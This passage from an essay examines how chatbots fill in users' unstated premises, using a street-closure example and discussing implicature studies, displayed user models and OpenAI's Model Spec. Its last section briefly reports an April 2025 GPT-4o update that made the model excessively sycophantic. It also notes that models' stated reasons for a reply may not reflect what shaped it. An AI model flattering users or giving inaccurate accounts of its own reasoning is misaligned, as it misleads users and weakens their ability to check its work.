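One unstated fact in the main street argument is that a moving car can injure a child. Advice about accidents depends completely on this fact, but hardly anyone would reject it, so the model should rely on it without comment. Asking "Do you believe that cars can injure children?" would waste the user's time and might sound sarcastic.

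Other factual gaps need more care. Nobody in the town disputes whether buses use the main street, but the model may not have this information, and a plan to close the street would have to account for any buses. The model should look this up or ask the user. Factual claims can also be controversial, as some of Boltužić and Šnajder's premises about marijuana were.

Now suppose the user asks for a speech to the council, and the candidate premise is that children's safety outweighs any inconvenience to drivers. The speech depends on whether the user holds this premise, because someone who does has little reason to welcome a compromise that leaves some of the danger in place. The user's two sentences don't make clear whether they hold it, and one speech cannot both welcome a compromise and reject it. Under the rule, the model should therefore ask.

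"Would you accept a closure during school hours only?" is a better question for the model to ask than "Does children's safety always matter more than drivers' convenience?" Many people would say yes to the second question in the abstract and still accept a compromise. The parent can answer the first without a theory of how to weigh safety against convenience, and the café owner can say no to it without mentioning the tables. Either answer settles what the speech should demand, so the model has no reason to attribute a value to anyone.

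The rule's main weakness is that it relies on the model to judge what people would disagree about, and the model may apply its own standards, as it may with charity. If a model treats it as obvious that a city should weigh safety against convenience, it would build that premise into the speech without comment, even for a parent who rejects it.

### What kind of help the user wants

If the user sends the two sentences without a question, the model also has to work out why the user sent them. The user may want to know how cities close streets, want help with a petition, or just be upset after seeing a near miss. These purposes match the three categories in Hota and Jokinen's study of implicature. A user who is upset may not find a question about missing premises useful.

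Hota and Jokinen also tested whether models write better replies when their instructions draw attention to the user's implied purpose. For example, "I don't know how to start this assignment" is a statement, but its writer probably wants help. Participants rated the replies written with these instructions as more relevant and of higher quality than ordinary replies. In a follow-up, new participants compared some of the replies side by side and more often chose the ones written with the instructions.

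These results suggest that people like replies that act on a reasonable guess about what a message is for. They don't show that the guesses were right, because the researchers wrote the prompts themselves and there was no real user whose purpose they could check. The follow-up used only selected pairs of replies. The instructions also gave the model other guidance, so attention to the implied purpose may not explain the whole improvement.

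### Showing users the model's guess

A chatbot could display its assumptions next to its reply, perhaps as a list like the "mental models" that Cheng and colleagues had models write. Crowdworkers chose among these guesses and rated the accuracy of the one they picked from 1 to 5. The average was 4.3 for GPT-4o and 3.7 for both Gemini and the larger Llama.

These are good scores, but people gave them to guesses they had just chosen as the best of three. They often chose a guess other than the model's first, so showing only the first would sometimes leave out the one a reader would prefer. This is a reason to show several.

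Some guesses about a user would not help answer the question even if they were accurate. One user in the study asked about the deadline for an MPhil, a research degree, in Hong Kong. The small model Qwen-7B assigned a 60% probability to the user being a student or somebody helping one, 30% to their being an educational adviser, and 10% to their being just curious. None of this affects the deadline. Hong Kong has several universities whose deadlines may differ, so it would be useful to ask which one the user meant or to list several deadlines.

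Users can correct a model's mistakes about them, but they are less likely to correct an important mistake that they share. In a set of messages that contain false beliefs about cancer, a woman asked how soon after her husband's colostomy surgery they could expect to travel. Gemini gave the assumption that she was right a score of 1.0, the maximum, and explained that her plan to travel was completely reasonable. If a chatbot had displayed this assumption, she would probably have agreed with it.

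Researchers have also built a prototype dashboard that shows a model's internal estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status during a conversation, and lets the user change them. Most people can immediately tell whether an estimate of their age is right, but a premise the model has filled in is harder to check. Given the choice blindness studies, developers should not assume that users will correct a wrong premise just because they can see it.

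Another approach is to teach users to look for assumptions themselves. Frank Cheng (2026) describes a workshop for students who already use ordinary chatbots. It teaches them to identify the assumptions behind an answer, work out the conditions it leaves out, and compare other ways of framing the question before they accept the answer. A café owner with this training could ask why a campaign plan proposes a closure during school hours, and how the plan would change if the aim were to bring people to the street in the evening. This works with any chatbot, but users must take the time to do it, and those who trust an answer have the least reason to check it.

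### What developers tell their models

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. In February 2025, OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec* said that models should work to understand a user's goals and "clarify assumptions and uncertain details". In the October version, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of an assistant that deletes all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop". To avoid such mistakes, OpenAI wants the model to consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask questions where appropriate. The rule above likewise starts by considering whether the answer depends on the premise.

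OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about two opposite errors. A model that "follows instructions only literally" is least useful in situations the user did not anticipate, while one that "privately decides" what someone really wants substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The Spec allows a model to consider what the user might think after learning more or reflecting, as long as it does not treat this prediction as "a decision the user has already made".

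For example, a model might expect the parent would settle for a crossing guard after thinking about it. Under this guidance, it can mention the guard, but it should still write the speech supporting the closure, as the parent asked. The same distinction is useful for beliefs. A model may be right that the parent would accept an argument for car-free town centres if they heard it, but that doesn't mean the parent accepts it now.

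KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German article, summarises a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on how models should use memories, files and earlier conversations. The model should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and should not treat a single request as a lasting preference. An inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction of equal or higher rank. When something is unclear or sensitive, or an action would be costly, the model should state its assumption or ask. For instance, an agent that pays bills automatically should check with the user if a payee's bank details have changed.

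These triggers cover most of the cases where the rule above calls for labelling or asking. But they work only if the model detects that something is unclear. If it generates only the premise about danger, it will treat the main street argument as clear.

The same section warns that information may suit a private reply but not a document that others will read. In the Spec's example, the model must not reveal a user's pregnancy in a draft to her colleagues, even though she has told the model about it. If the café owner had told the model about the tables, it should keep them out of a letter to the council unless the owner wanted to mention them. It could still use that information to ask for a closure that includes the evening. So a model may have good reason not to state a user's real premise even when it knows what that premise is.

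Mowshowitz summarises part of this section as advice to work information about the user into replies silently or naturally where possible. This saves everyone time when the information is a preference such as British spelling, but when it is an inferred belief, it produces the kind of attribution that users are least likely to notice. As a safeguard, the Spec requires models to answer questions about their use of context fully and accurately, as KIberblick reports, but users have to suspect something before they ask.

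Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new version is that many of its examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The changed bank details are one such example, because almost anyone would check them before paying. Choosing between two plausible premises in a speech is harder, since neither is private information and a mistake costs no money.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the Spec also calls for models to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. For a user who is still working out why the street should close, this favours a reply that leaves the premise open. A draft with a labelled assumption would better serve a user who needs a finished letter by tonight.

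Mowshowitz contrasts the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution for Claude with the Spec's principles and rules of action. A rule that a model must separate what users said from what it inferred is fairly easy to test, because anyone can compare a reply with the conversation. Testing whether a model has a respectful character is harder, but such a character might help in cases that no rule anticipates. Both approaches depend on the model's judgment when a user has written only two sentences.

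### Policy and behaviour

Models may not follow their developers' written policies. OpenAI admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Model Spec (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers and found gaps between the developers' published guidelines and their models' behaviour. It also cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, although the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy.

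*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presented OpenAI's own tests of how well models follow the Spec. The Spec's section on context appeared seven months later, so results from the original tests cannot show whether models now separate what users said from what the models inferred.

KIberblick suggests that users check by asking a model why it personalised an answer. This is easy, but a model's stated assumptions are an unreliable guide to what shaped its reply. A better check is to make the same request with and without the saved information and compare the answers. If the café owner's campaign plan is for a closure during school hours both times, the model has probably not used the saved information about the tables. If the letter to the council mentions the tables only when the saved information is available, the model has used it in the wrong place.
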